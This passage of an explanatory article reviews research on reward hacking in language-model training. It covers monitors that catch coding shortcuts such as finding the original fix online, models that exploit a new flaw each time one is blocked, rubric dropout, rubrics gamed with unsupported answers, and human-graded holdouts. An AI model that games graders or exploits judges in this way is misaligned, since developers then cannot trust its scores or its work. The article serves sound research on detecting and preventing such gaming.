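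A separate monitor can also check how the model reached its solution. In another experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, the monitor looked for shortcuts such as finding the original fix online, and training penalised them. Across three coding benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor defined what counted as a shortcut, so the 0.56% excludes any it missed. The Qwen group regularly reviewed new attempts and updated the monitor, because a stronger model may find new shortcuts.

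When Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw in each of four runs, the model exploited another every time. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the model-written tests meant to block bad patches also rejected the correct fix, so developers should run every new test on a known good solution before using it in training.

### Hiding criteria and improving rubrics

A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns less if the rewarded criteria keep changing. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked progress on separate benchmarks.

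The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model on the science benchmark.

| Criteria hidden | Highest score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding half of the criteria improved the late average by 7 points, but the score still fell far below its peak. On medical questions, the late gain was 2 points for this model and at most 3 for the smaller ones. Hiding 60% was slightly worse than hiding nothing, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

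Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than hiding criteria. With no criteria hidden, the science model's peak score was about 10 points higher than its average late in training with half of them hidden. But the training judge's score kept rising, so a developer would have needed another measure to know when to stop.

Hiding the criteria also doesn't help if they omit a necessary requirement. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence couldn't answer, where a good rubric should reward saying so. Another model tried to get a high score with an unsupported answer. It succeeded on 8 to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the success rate was at least 36% with model-written rubrics but zero with rubrics based on an explicit list of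 permitted and prohibited claims.

These results support stating forbidden faults clearly, but the exact rates are uncertain. The measured success rate against one model's rubrics rose from 33.3% to as much as 75.6% when Qin and colleagues changed only the set-up that checked the answers.

### Changing judges and keeping human grades

There is strong evidence that using a better judge reduces wrong credit, at least in the medical and science experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. A separate panel also revealed the problem while the training judge's scores were still rising. But the misleading outputs in the study by Liu and colleagues fooled judges that were not directly used in training. Rotating several judges might make individual quirks harder to exploit, but it wouldn't protect against a weakness they share.

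A human-graded holdout is a set of tasks that developers keep out of training and have experts grade. It can show when the judge's scores stop reflecting the quality of the work, but it doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the judge. The main support for it comes from examples like the March 2026 study, where people noticed what the reference judge had missed. None of the experiments above tested whether regular expert grading leads to a better final model.

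Choosing a model by its holdout score can also inflate that score. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training, all with a true pass rate of 50%, and experts grade 200 new solutions from each. Chance alone would make the highest-scoring version look about 6 or 7 percentage points better than it is. The developer should therefore have experts grade the chosen version again on new tasks.
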